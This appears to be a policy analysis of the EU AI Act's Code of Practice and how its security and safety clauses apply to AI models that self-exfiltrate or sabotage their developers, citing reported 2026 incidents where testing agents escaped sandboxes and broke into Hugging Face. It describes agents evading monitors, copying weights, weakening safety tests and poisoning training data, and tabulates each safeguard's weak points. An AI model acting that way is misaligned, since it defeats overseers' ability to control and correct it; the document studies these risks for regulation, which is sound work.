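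The greatest progress has been in specific safeguards. In its August plan, OpenAI states which work it monitors, roughly what the monitoring costs and how quickly staff must respond. This is far more precise than a research direction. But OpenAI set out these rules in blog posts and an incident report rather than in a revised framework. If it dropped the 30-minute rule, an outsider comparing versions of its frameworks might not notice.

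### Whether control can last

OpenAI expects control to keep up with more capable models. It predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models, and that its safeguards will therefore "scale with model capability". If each generation of models is both more dangerous and better at guarding against other models, the danger need not outgrow the safeguards.

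That depends on the company being able to trust its monitors. A monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches may have the same blind spots, or the same unwanted aims. An older model may be easier to trust but less able to understand what a newer one is doing.

At the highest tier for loss of control in OpenAI's governance framework, monitoring a model and its reasoning "cannot reliably detect or rule out" that the model is evading human control. Anthropic gives a similar warning in its policy. Once models can automate AI research, they may be producing much of the evidence about risk, and the company would have to consider the possibility that they had manipulated it. Both companies therefore expect the methods they rely on to become less dependable.

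Some critics therefore see control as a stopgap. After the July attack, thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* argued that better infrastructure and safeguards "will not be enough" if models keep improving. Developers would have to fix the training that produces the behaviour, and they do not yet know how. That is a good argument against relying on control alone, but it is also a reason to have control, since companies are already using these models.

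*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), by Google DeepMind's alignment team, describes research that should help companies keep their models' reasoning readable for longer. This stopgap can be valuable if people use the extra time, which the team believes allows better scientific study of powerful models, better investigation of future incidents and better monitors.

Some kinds of control measures will probably weaken faster than others. Monitoring a model's reasoning stops being useful once the reasoning no longer reflects what the model is doing. Barriers around the weights may last longer because they do not require anyone to understand the model. However, the July agents exploited previously unknown flaws, so the barriers will need constant repair. Reviewing a model's work becomes harder once the model is better at the work than its reviewers. Control is therefore more likely to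 remain effective against self-exfiltration than against sabotage.

### Whether control takes effort from alignment

Control and alignment need some of the same researchers and computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the July attack that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to both alignment research and monitoring, in remarks quoted by thezvi. Both can therefore expand at the same time, at least while a company is willing to slow the training of new models to free up resources for them.

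Good control may make a misaligned model look as if it has been fixed. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, criticises OpenAI for describing its product safeguards as reducing misalignment. The author fears that companies are confusing treating the symptoms with reducing the misalignment itself. A company that believes it has fixed a model may give it more access, even though the model still has the same tendencies and has only been stopped from acting on them.

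Anthropic's recent changes to its public roadmap give the concern little support, because a change in public targets is weak evidence of how much alignment research a company does. In October 2026 Anthropic retired the roadmap's main alignment goal while adding to its security goals. It said it had met much of the old goal, and that one of the checks involved, a review of training data, had found nothing its existing processes had missed. It is still deciding what should replace the goal.

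Control can also help alignment directly. OpenAI's review of its models' reasoning exposed the faulty training rewards behind some of the July behaviour, which alignment researchers would need to know about to correct them. The company's plan includes thresholds for when bad behaviour during training calls for immediate containment, changes to the current run or changes before the next one. Its monitors will improve its training if it acts on those thresholds, but if it only blocks the bad actions, the next model may have the same tendencies and be more able to act on them.

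## What the Code requires, clause by clause

Companies write their own frameworks and can weaken them, but the Code sets some requirements that a signatory cannot change. Most of the requirements relevant to control measures are in Commitment 6, on security mitigations, and in Appendix 4, which gives the details. Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, covers other control measures but prescribes much less.

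### The Security Goal and the means of reaching it

Under Measure 6.1, a signatory defines a Security Goal, which names the threat actors that its security mitigations should withstand. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any others the signatory expects to face. The signatory must also consider its models' current and expected capabilities. A more capable model is more valuable to an outside thief, and it is also a stronger attacker if the threat is the model itself, so a Security Goal can go out of date with each new model.

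Measure 6.2 requires appropriate mitigations to meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix sets out numbered objectives, each followed by a point (a) listing the means of achieving it. For example, one objective is to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, and the listed means is a sandbox. The objectives are binding, but a company may replace the listed means, for instance because its computer systems are unusual. It must then use other security mitigations that achieve the same objective and justify the change in its Model Report.

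A company could therefore run its agents on separate machines with no connection to the weights, rather than using virtual machines. It probably could not replace a sandbox with better alignment training, because the substitute must itself be a security mitigation. On this point the Code does require control, meaning a barrier that works even if the model's training has failed.

Appendix 4.4 calls only for a "reduction" of the risks of self-exfiltration and sabotage, which is less demanding than the "prevention" of unauthorised copying of weights to unmanaged devices that Appendix 4.2 calls for. Almost any sandbox reduces the risk a little. To show that a weak one breaches the Code, the AI Office would have to rely on the word "appropriate" or on the company's own Security Goal, which is easy to meet if it is vague.

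### When the security duties apply

A signatory may phase in the required mitigations as a model's capabilities grow, so it need not guard the earliest, nearly useless checkpoints as strictly as a finished model. This works only if someone notices when the model has become more capable, and the Code's lighter tests during training happen only at trigger points that the company picks. The phasing also depends on the model's capabilities and not on its tendencies. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply over one of OpenAI's training runs, which would be a reason to strengthen a sandbox even if capability scores had barely moved.

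Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, likewise states that a company needs strong security if its model matches or exceeds every open-weight model.

According to the Code's glossary, the comparison is between individual versions of models. The duty can therefore begin partway through training, when a checkpoint catches up with the best open model, and end when somebody publishes a stronger open model. The Code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. If a company's model is better than every open model at cyber-attacks but worse at most other things, stealing it would still give the thief something new. Signatories must interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic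 risk, so the better reading is that such a model is not exempt.

The exemption could cover many models. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs said they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP might include hundreds of models within a few years. Many of those would presumably be weaker than the best open model. Their providers would still have to comply with Commitment 5, which has no such exemption.

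### The four safeguards against insiders

Appendix 4.4 begins with a general duty to protect against insider threats, including self-exfiltration and sabotage by models. It then sets out four objectives and lists one means of achieving each.

#### Background checks

Companies must vet employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who might reasonably gain that ability. They must also vet people with access to the systems that manage permissions, since an administrator can let others in. The requirement doesn't cover someone who only writes safety tests or collects training data, although that person is well placed to commit sabotage. The Code also doesn't require companies to repeat the checks, so a company may miss a researcher who becomes disgruntled after five years in the job.

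A model has no employment history or criminal record to check. Still, the objective is to protect the weights from "insider threats attempting to gain work-related access", and insider threats include AI models. One could argue that a company should therefore vet a model before giving it such access, for example by testing how it behaves with similar permissions. That reading stretches the text, and the case for vetting is weak even for people. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes personnel security as a domain of customs and practices, many of which have "little solid basis in evidence".

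#### Staff training

Companies must train staff to recognise and report insider threats. The Code's definition covers models as well as people, so staff should also learn to recognise, for example, an agent probing the limits of its sandbox. Such training might have helped OpenAI's staff, who dismissed a genuine alert in June 2026.

Training is only useful if reports lead to action. Measure 8.3 mentions active reporting channels as a possible sign of a healthy risk culture but does not require them. Appendix 4.5 requires a security team that responds to malicious activity. Neither gives the person who notices a problem the authority to pause a model.

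#### Sandboxes

The measure the Code lists against self-exfiltration is "sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and code execution isolation". Sandboxes limit the damage when an agent runs code, which is probably its most direct route to the weights. They are less useful against an agent with a legitimate reason to handle weights, such as one that restarts training runs, or against one that persuades an employee to copy a file.

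The Code does not specify how strong a sandbox must be or what an agent may connect to from inside it. In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents misused a shared internal service. A virtual machine offers little protection if the agent inside it can connect to a service like that.

The Code also leaves a gap for smaller models. Its general duty covers them as possible insider threats, but it lists sandboxes only for models with systemic risk.

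#### Checks of training data

To reduce the risk of sabotage, a company must check its training data for signs of tampering. The check can also catch text that an outsider planted on a public website. It may not add much work, because Measure 3.1 already suggests reviewing training data to gather information about risks.

A check can find only tampering that leaves recognisable signs, and the Code does not specify how much of the data a company must examine. Anthropic's review of its training data found nothing new, which could mean the data was clean or that such reviews find little.

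### Rules on access to the weights

Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 protect "unreleased" weights against both people and software, so they also restrict models. Weights are probably "unreleased" if the public cannot download them, even if the company sells access to the model, because Commitment 6 applies until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

| Listed safeguard | How it restricts a model | Weak point |
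|---|---|---|
| Register of every device and location that stores weights | An unexpected copy is easier to recognise | Somebody has to look for copies that are not on the register |
| Access management, with alerts about copying to unmanaged devices | Can reveal self-exfiltration while it is happening | The alerts need not cover copying to another company-managed device |
| Encryption during storage and transport | A stolen file is useless without the key | An agent with permission to use the key can misuse it |
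| Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into temporary memory | No readable copy remains on a disk | The weights are readable in memory while the model runs |
| Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data during use | Other software on the machine cannot easily read the weights | Required only "as appropriate" |
| Explicit authorisation of software and people, checked at least every six months | An agent's software needs authorisation to reach the weights | An agent's tasks can change many times in six months |
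| Security review of software that can reach the weights | Can remove flaws that an agent might exploit | The review may be automated, and could itself rely on a model |
| Limits on how fast data can leave | Copying takes longer | Legitimate work may take longer too |

Limits on output are well suited to weights because the files are so large. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the storage needs of frontier models in the terabytes. Copying two terabytes would take about 23 days at one megabyte per second, which gives staff plenty of time to notice, but less than six hours at 100 megabytes per second. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

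With all of these safeguards in place, a sandbox would be only one of several barriers between a model and its weights. The safeguards do very little against sabotage, because a model can spoil a safety test without accessing the weights.

### Control measures among the safety mitigations

Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations that are appropriate and robust enough to withstand deliberate attack. Measure 5.1 lists eight types of mitigation as examples. Point (8) includes "defending against a model's ability to subvert its other safety mitigations", which is the Code's plainest description of a control measure. It also mentions transparency into a model's reasoning, and point (2) covers monitoring inputs and outputs.

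Point (8) is weaker than it looks. It is one example among several, so a company may leave it out without giving a reason, whereas the company must justify any departure from the means in Appendix 4. It also covers only attacks on other *safety* mitigations and does not mention security mitigations, such as the model's sandbox or the access controls on its weights.

The Code calls these mitigations "emerging". That was fair in July 2025, but OpenAI now monitors its more capable models' reasoning as a rule, so a company would find it hard to argue that this method is too experimental to use.

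### Why the safety or security label matters

The Code does not explain how to classify a measure that serves both safety and security, although the choice of label has practical effects. METR's example framework lists several security-sounding measures as safety mitigations, including a ban on AI systems directly accessing weights and a requirement that several people approve changes to training datasets.

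| | Safety mitigation | Security mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the listed measures | Examples to choose from | Required, unless the company uses an equivalent |
| Models weaker than the best open model | Covered | Exempt |
| How the company must test the measure | Model evaluations, including under attack (Appendix 3.3) | Security assurance, such as red-teaming (Appendix 4.5) |
| Test aimed at insiders | None listed | Periodic personnel integrity testing |

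Appendix 3.3 sets the more thorough test for a control measure. A signatory has to assess how far a safety mitigation works as planned, whether anything has circumvented, deactivated or subverted it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. A company that relies heavily on a monitor that reads a model's reasoning therefore needs to find out whether the model could evade the monitor.

Under Appendix 4.5, the company must obtain assurance that its security mitigations meet the Security Goal. The listed means include software that detects intrusions, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and frequent red-teaming, in which friendly attackers look for weaknesses. The company needs independent reviews only if it lacks the expertise itself. Most of these measures would help against a model as well as a hacker.

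For insider safeguards, however, the only listed means is "periodic personnel integrity testing". In such a test, a company might offer an employee a fake bribe and record whether they report it. The company could put its agents in sandboxes, test its staff's honesty, and complete both lists without ever having a capable model try to escape.

That would not be enough to comply, because the objective is wider than the listed means. The company has to validate its "insider threat security mitigations", which include a sandbox against self-exfiltration, and testing people cannot validate a sandbox. The safety margin in Measure 4.1 supports the same conclusion. It must allow for the possibility that security mitigations fail, and a company can hardly estimate how likely that is without testing them.

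Some of the thinking behind personnel tests might carry over to models. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) argues that few people are thinking seriously about the harm trusted AI insiders could do to an organisation, and draws on personnel security for ideas. Pistillo and colleagues match self-exfiltration and sabotage by models to existing American categories of insider risk, such as theft of government property and cyber threats. An integrity test for a model would give it a realistic opportunity to misuse its access and record what it does. The model might recognise the test, just as an employee might recognise that a bribe was staged.

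Nothing in the Code prevents a company from treating a control measure as both a safety and a security mitigation, and this is the safest course when the measure serves both purposes. Otherwise, a company might avoid the tests in Appendix 3.3 by calling its monitor a security tool.

### Sabotage without a listed safeguard

Checking training data is the only means the Code lists specifically against sabotage. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report gives an idea of how much this leaves out. It considered nine pathways by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, seven of which mainly concern the developer's own models and work.

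| Pathway | Listed means in Appendix 4.4 |
|---|---|
| Underperforming across many pieces of safety research | None |
| Sabotaging particular pieces of safety research | None |
| Planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models | None |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Checks for tampering |
| Leaking information to sabotage the developer | None specifically, though a sandbox may help |
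| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Sandboxes |
| Keeping a rogue copy running inside the company | None specifically, though a sandbox may help |

The remaining two pathways are sabotage at other AI developers and in governments, which Appendix 4.4 probably does not cover.

Other clauses help only slightly. Appendix 4.3 requires security reviews of software that can access the weights, but the software that scores safety tests or monitors agents may not need that access. An agent could weaken either kind of software while the company complied with every listed safeguard.

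METR's example framework shows what a fuller list might look like. It has a separate risk tier for models that could sabotage a company's security, safety research, monitoring or future models. Before using such a model internally, the framework's imaginary company gives its agents only the permissions they need and requires human oversight of high-stakes decisions. It also periodically scans its code, data and research for sabotage and tests whether the safeguards work. METR cautions that the Code does not prescribe these measures and that they may not be enough.

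#### Whether "appropriate" and "state of the art" fill the gap

Under the Code's glossary, a measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. It may follow best practice (the methods that providers of these models accept as the best), draw on the "state of the art" (the forefront of research, governance and technology), or go beyond it.

The case that these terms fill the gap is fairly strong. Measure 6.2 requires appropriate mitigations, and the ones it lists are only a minimum. If agents write a company's safety tests and nothing would reveal a deliberately weak test, the company's mitigations are not suitable for preventing sabotage. Under one of the recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. By late 2026 the state of the art clearly included more than data checks, since OpenAI was monitoring its agents'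 actions and reasoning and Anthropic was building central records of its AI development.

A company might argue that following the list is enough, because the European Commission describes the chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices". This argument has weakened since July 2025, because the state of the art changes. A better argument is that Measure 6.2 does not mention the state of the art. The Code explicitly requires it for model evaluations and risk modelling, so the drafters may have meant to ask for less here. The word "often" in the recital also leaves room for exceptions.

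Best practice adds little, because it depends on what providers already accept. If no provider protected its evaluation software, best practice would not require any of them to start. The common standard was low in December 2025, judging by what Stelling and colleagues found in companies' frameworks.

The general terms therefore require a company to deal with sabotage of code, tests and monitoring, but do not specify how.

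### The RAND report as a benchmark

RAND's 2024 report is the only security benchmark the Code names. The Code cites it as an example of guidance that a company can compare its safeguards with in a Model Report, so a signatory does not have to reach any particular RAND level. RAND wrote that its levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts, identifies 38 ways of attacking weights, and estimates how feasible each is for five classes of attacker. It then defines a security level for each class.

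| Level | Attacks that the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024 |

The Code's safeguards fall at several of these levels. RAND introduces strong encryption of weights and monitoring of copies at SL2, restricted software interfaces at SL3, and confidential computing and employee integrity tests at SL4. A company that adopted everything in Appendix 4 would have some SL4 measures but might lack some SL3 measures, such as a rule requiring several people to authorise the most sensitive access.

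RAND's advice on protecting weights from people also helps protect them from models. Its central recommendation at SL3 is to reduce the number of ways to reach the weights, which limits agents as much as employees. The experts agreed that insiders were a major source of risk but disagreed on how far to restrict access. Some thought weights could be secure only if the number of authorised people fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

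RAND's scale is a poor benchmark for sabotage. The report covers only the theft, copying and imitation of weights, and deliberately excludes the poisoning of training data. The insiders in its SL3 definition are people, such as disgruntled employees. A high RAND level is therefore good evidence about theft, weaker evidence about self-exfiltration, and almost no evidence about sabotage.

Some later guidance covers what RAND left out. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, though the government intends to turn it into a global standard through ETSI, a European standards body. It lists data poisoning among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. However, it aims to set baseline security requirements for AI generally, and these fall far short of protecting a frontier developer against its own models.

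RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also extends its earlier scheme, keeping the 2024 levels for weights and adding five more for the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. The new levels help with "associated assets", which Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 leave unprotected. Such knowledge is harder to guard than weights because it is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The main remedy is to divide it up so that few people know everything. Giving one coding agent access to a company's entire code base would undo much of that division. Like the earlier report, this one is about theft and leaks, so companies still need to look elsewhere for guidance on sabotage.

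### California and New York

CSET suggested in July 2025 that the chapter might help shape what is expected of frontier developers around the world. California and New York have since passed laws that deal more explicitly with models that evade their developers' control, but the laws prescribe fewer safeguards.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one possible cause of a "catastrophic risk". The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. The framework must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law leaves the choice of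 safeguards to the company and has no equivalent of Appendix 4.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. For a company subject to all three sets of rules, the Code is the most specific about what to build, such as a sandbox or a register of weights. SB 53 is clearer that a developer must consider the risks of a model it uses only internally, which may fall outside the Code's risk assessment requirements.

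## What the AI Office can demand and find out

Most of what the AI Office knows about a company's control measures comes from documents the company writes itself. A signatory sends the office some of these documents routinely and keeps others in case the office asks for them. The AI Act also lets the European Commission demand more information, test models and require changes. The Commission first used these powers in August 2026, and by December it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' break-ins.

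### What signatories send and what they keep

The Model Report is more useful than the Framework for checking control measures because the provider must explain in it why one particular model is safe enough. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 specify what the report must contain.

| Measure | Main contents | What it could show about insider threats |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | The model's design, training, abilities, tendencies, versions and uses, and the principles it should follow | Whether the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models |
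| 7.2 | Why the risks are acceptable, with what safety margin, and what would undermine that judgement | Whether the margin allows for a model that subverts its safeguards |
| 7.3 | Risk analysis, test results, mitigations and their limits, and development plans for the next six months | The Security Goal, the sandboxes, and the reasons for replacing any listed safeguard |
| 7.4 | Available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers | Whether anyone outside the company has checked its claims |
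| 7.5 | Technical changes that could affect the risks of other models | Whether the model's reasoning has become harder for people to read |

The entry on a model's uses is the most relevant to sabotage. It covers past and expected use, so if a company's new model has already graded safety tests for another model, the report should mention it. But the Code does not specify how much detail to give. A company could write that it uses the model "in evaluation" without naming the tests, the model's permissions or the people who checked its work, and the AI Office would then have to ask for those details.

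Measure 7.3 gives the office some raw evidence as well as the company's summary. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any other samples that materially affect the company's understanding of a risk. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its runs, five random samples have only about a 5% chance of including an example. The office can ask for more samples, and would need to do so to look for rare misconduct.

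A company can forgo external evaluation if its model is similar to a safe reference model, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, but it must explain this in its Model Report. Outside security reviews are also optional for a company with its own experts, so the AI Office could receive a Model Report for a model whose sandbox nobody outside the company has examined.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The company must update the report if something materially undermines those reasons, as a serious incident or near miss might. It must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions.

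Under Measure 10.1, a signatory must keep further records that the AI Office can request. They include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations, which the signatory must retain for at least ten years after release. This list omits security mitigations, such as sandboxes. However, the signatory must also keep track of the measures and key decisions in its management of systemic risk, so it could not reasonably refuse to explain how it had chosen a sandbox.

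### Reporting a serious incident

Companies must report serious incidents whether or not the AI Office asks. Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration" of weights | 5 days |
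| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The period begins when the company learns, or has reason to suspect, that its model was involved. This is fair to a company that could not have known, but it gives a later deadline to a company that monitors its models badly. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. Those days would not count toward the period unless earlier warnings had given OpenAI reason to suspect its agents.

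The initial report must cover the dates of the incident, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It must also describe the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the company does not yet know something, it must say so in the report, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and the level of detail should match the severity of the incident. Later reports add a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed or the model circumvented, and related patterns such as earlier near misses.

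If a company found that an agent had copied its own weights to an unknown server, it would have five days to send the AI Office an initial report. It would then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. But if the company could not establish that every copy was gone, it might never be able to call the incident resolved, and the updates would have to continue.

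The Code sets no reporting deadline specifically for sabotage. An agent that secretly weakens a safety test may not have breached the company's cybersecurity or harmed anyone yet, so the company might not owe the AI Office an incident report. The company would probably have to revise its Model Report if the test had supported its case for releasing a model. Sabotage is therefore easier to leave unreported than self-exfiltration, the other threat named in Appendix 4.4, and it is also harder to detect.

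The EU rules also do not require an independent external investigation, which GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises. The paper points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only through outside researchers, government testers and disclosures by the companies involved. California's rules did not help in the Hugging Face case, which state officials said fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

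### The powers in Articles 91 to 93

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documents the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which can settle simple questions without a formal demand.

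Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model itself, either when the information it has received is not enough to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It can appoint independent experts, and the Commission can demand access to the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or other technical means, including source code. This matters for control measures because the office cannot tell from a company's written description of a sandbox whether a capable agent could escape it.

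Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to bring a provider into compliance, and can restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to serious and substantiated concern. During a structured dialogue, a provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

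These remedies suit products better than research, because withdrawing a model from the market would not affect copies the company runs for its own researchers. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says companies can also respond to a market restriction by saying they have fixed the problem or switched to another model. He wants regulators to specify which mitigations they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has solved its safety problems.

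The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the substantive rules, for withholding access to a model or for failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing an information request is also punishable. Giving incomplete or misleading answers is punishable too, and this rule may be the most useful for control measures because the office depends so heavily on what companies tell it.

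### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complicated than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

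Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests on 29 August. More than 30 providers received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), but the Commission did not publish the full list. The requests covered security, independent external testing and monitoring of models after release. On security, the office asked whether companies ran their models in environments that the models could not break out of, according to remarks by Virkkunen reported in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). This is close to asking whether a company has the sandbox listed in Appendix 4.4.

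A second set of requests, in October, went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation into the two companies, though the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. The October questions were much more specific than those in August, though some later coverage treats the two sets as one. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every instance of a model breaching containment, whether it had affected the EU, and how they had since changed their risk assessments and safety and security practices.

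The question about every breach covered more than the duty to report serious incidents. An agent that left its sandbox but did no damage might not trigger a report, but the companies had to include it in their answers. The office could compare those answers with what the companies had already disclosed. Anthropic's first search of its records had missed a break-in, so the completeness of each answer would depend on how thoroughly the company had searched.

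Both companies replied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". Nobody has published the replies, and the Commission has made no finding against either company.

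The office has asked two rounds of questions in about two months, which is fairly quick for a new regulator. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the first round a necessary step but warned that information requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act". The office has not announced a model evaluation under Article 92, which would show it more than a company's own answers can.

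### Whether the Act covers models before release

Formal proceedings would have to deal with the fact that every break-in happened during testing, and that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model OpenAI had never released. Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Several lawyers are less sure that the rules apply at all.

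#### The argument that they are outside the Act

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the German think tank cep, argues that this exclusion covers the July tests. He adds that the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market, which leaves no clear channel for reporting a case like this to the AI Office.

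The Act's definitions support him. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Huxiu points out that these definitions reinforce one another. On a literal reading, a company that never supplies its model to anyone has no general-purpose model, is not a provider and has no duty under Article 55.

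This is how product law usually works. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions. A car maker does not need approval for a prototype on its own test track. The comparison no longer holds if the prototype leaves the track, as a model would if it exfiltrated itself, and the Act does not clearly provide for that case.

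#### The argument that the duties start earlier

The Commission told Soares that the obligations to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Signatories accept a similar principle in the Code's first recital, which covers development before and after release. The Code cannot extend the Act, so the recital would not settle a dispute in court. But Article 55 of the Act refers to systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, and those words would have little effect if the Act did not cover any development before release.

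The lifecycle argument works best for a model that eventually goes on sale. When the company releases it, the AI Office can ask whether the company managed the risks during training and testing, and any earlier failures become part of the record. If the model stays in the laboratory, there is no release to prompt that question.

The Act could still cover some unreleased models in two ways. One is to treat them as versions of a model already on the market. The Commission treats a provider's later versions as the same model, so a research version built on the same pre-training run as a commercial product might count as already on the market, depending on how the company built it.

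The other is to treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. Recital 97 of the Act exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The wording implies that internal uses failing either condition may count. For instance, a model that monitors a company's commercial chatbot could be essential to that service even if customers never use it directly. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope, and considers the question especially important for AI systems that help to create their successors. Recital 97 gives much less support for covering a model that a company is only testing.

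#### The argument from effects

Commission officials reportedly think the research exemption stops applying once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. This comes from an article on a small news site, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), and the Commission has not published this reading. However, it is consistent with the October requests, which included a question about whether the breaches had affected the EU.

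The Act's wording gives this view some support. The last sentence of Article 2(8) removes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and agents that attack a real company are acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to run a simulation. The purpose of the exemption is a better argument. Lawmakers could leave research alone because it was supposed to stay in the laboratory, and that reason no longer applies once its effects reach the outside world.

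The Commission has a good case that the Act covers the development of models that reach the market, but a weaker case that it covers research models that never do. Stanciuc reported that Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would probably find it easier to connect that failure to a model the company sells.

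The AI Office could also rely on the duty of adequate cybersecurity, which depends less on the escaped model's legal status because OpenAI also has models with systemic risk on the market. If an unreleased agent could reach those models' weights or the systems that protect them, OpenAI's security for them might be inadequate. The July agents gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers, so the AI Office could reasonably ask what that access would have let them reach.

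### How the rules applied to OpenAI's incidents

OpenAI treated its three best-known incidents differently.

| Incident | What OpenAI gave the Commission | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Notified the authorities | Mostly an unreleased model in an internal test |
| German wiki | Filed an incident report, on an undisclosed date | No clear harm |
| RubyGems | No formal report by September | Unclear whether it was serious enough |

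#### Hugging Face

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, disagrees with Küsters and considers the Hugging Face attack reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. The mix of models involved helps explain both points. A few of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, so the exemption for unreleased models could not cover them. Even a model's indirect involvement is enough to require a report. If OpenAI had run the same test with only its research model, this argument would not have applied.

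The timing also complicates any penalty. The attack took place in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. A company could argue that the Commission should not punish what happened before its powers began. That argument would be harder to make about failures that continued into August, such as an unreported incident or a weak sandbox still in use.

#### The German wiki

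The Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report about the wiki. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that such documents are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. He would not say when the report arrived, which TNW considers the crucial detail because the Act requires reports without undue delay.

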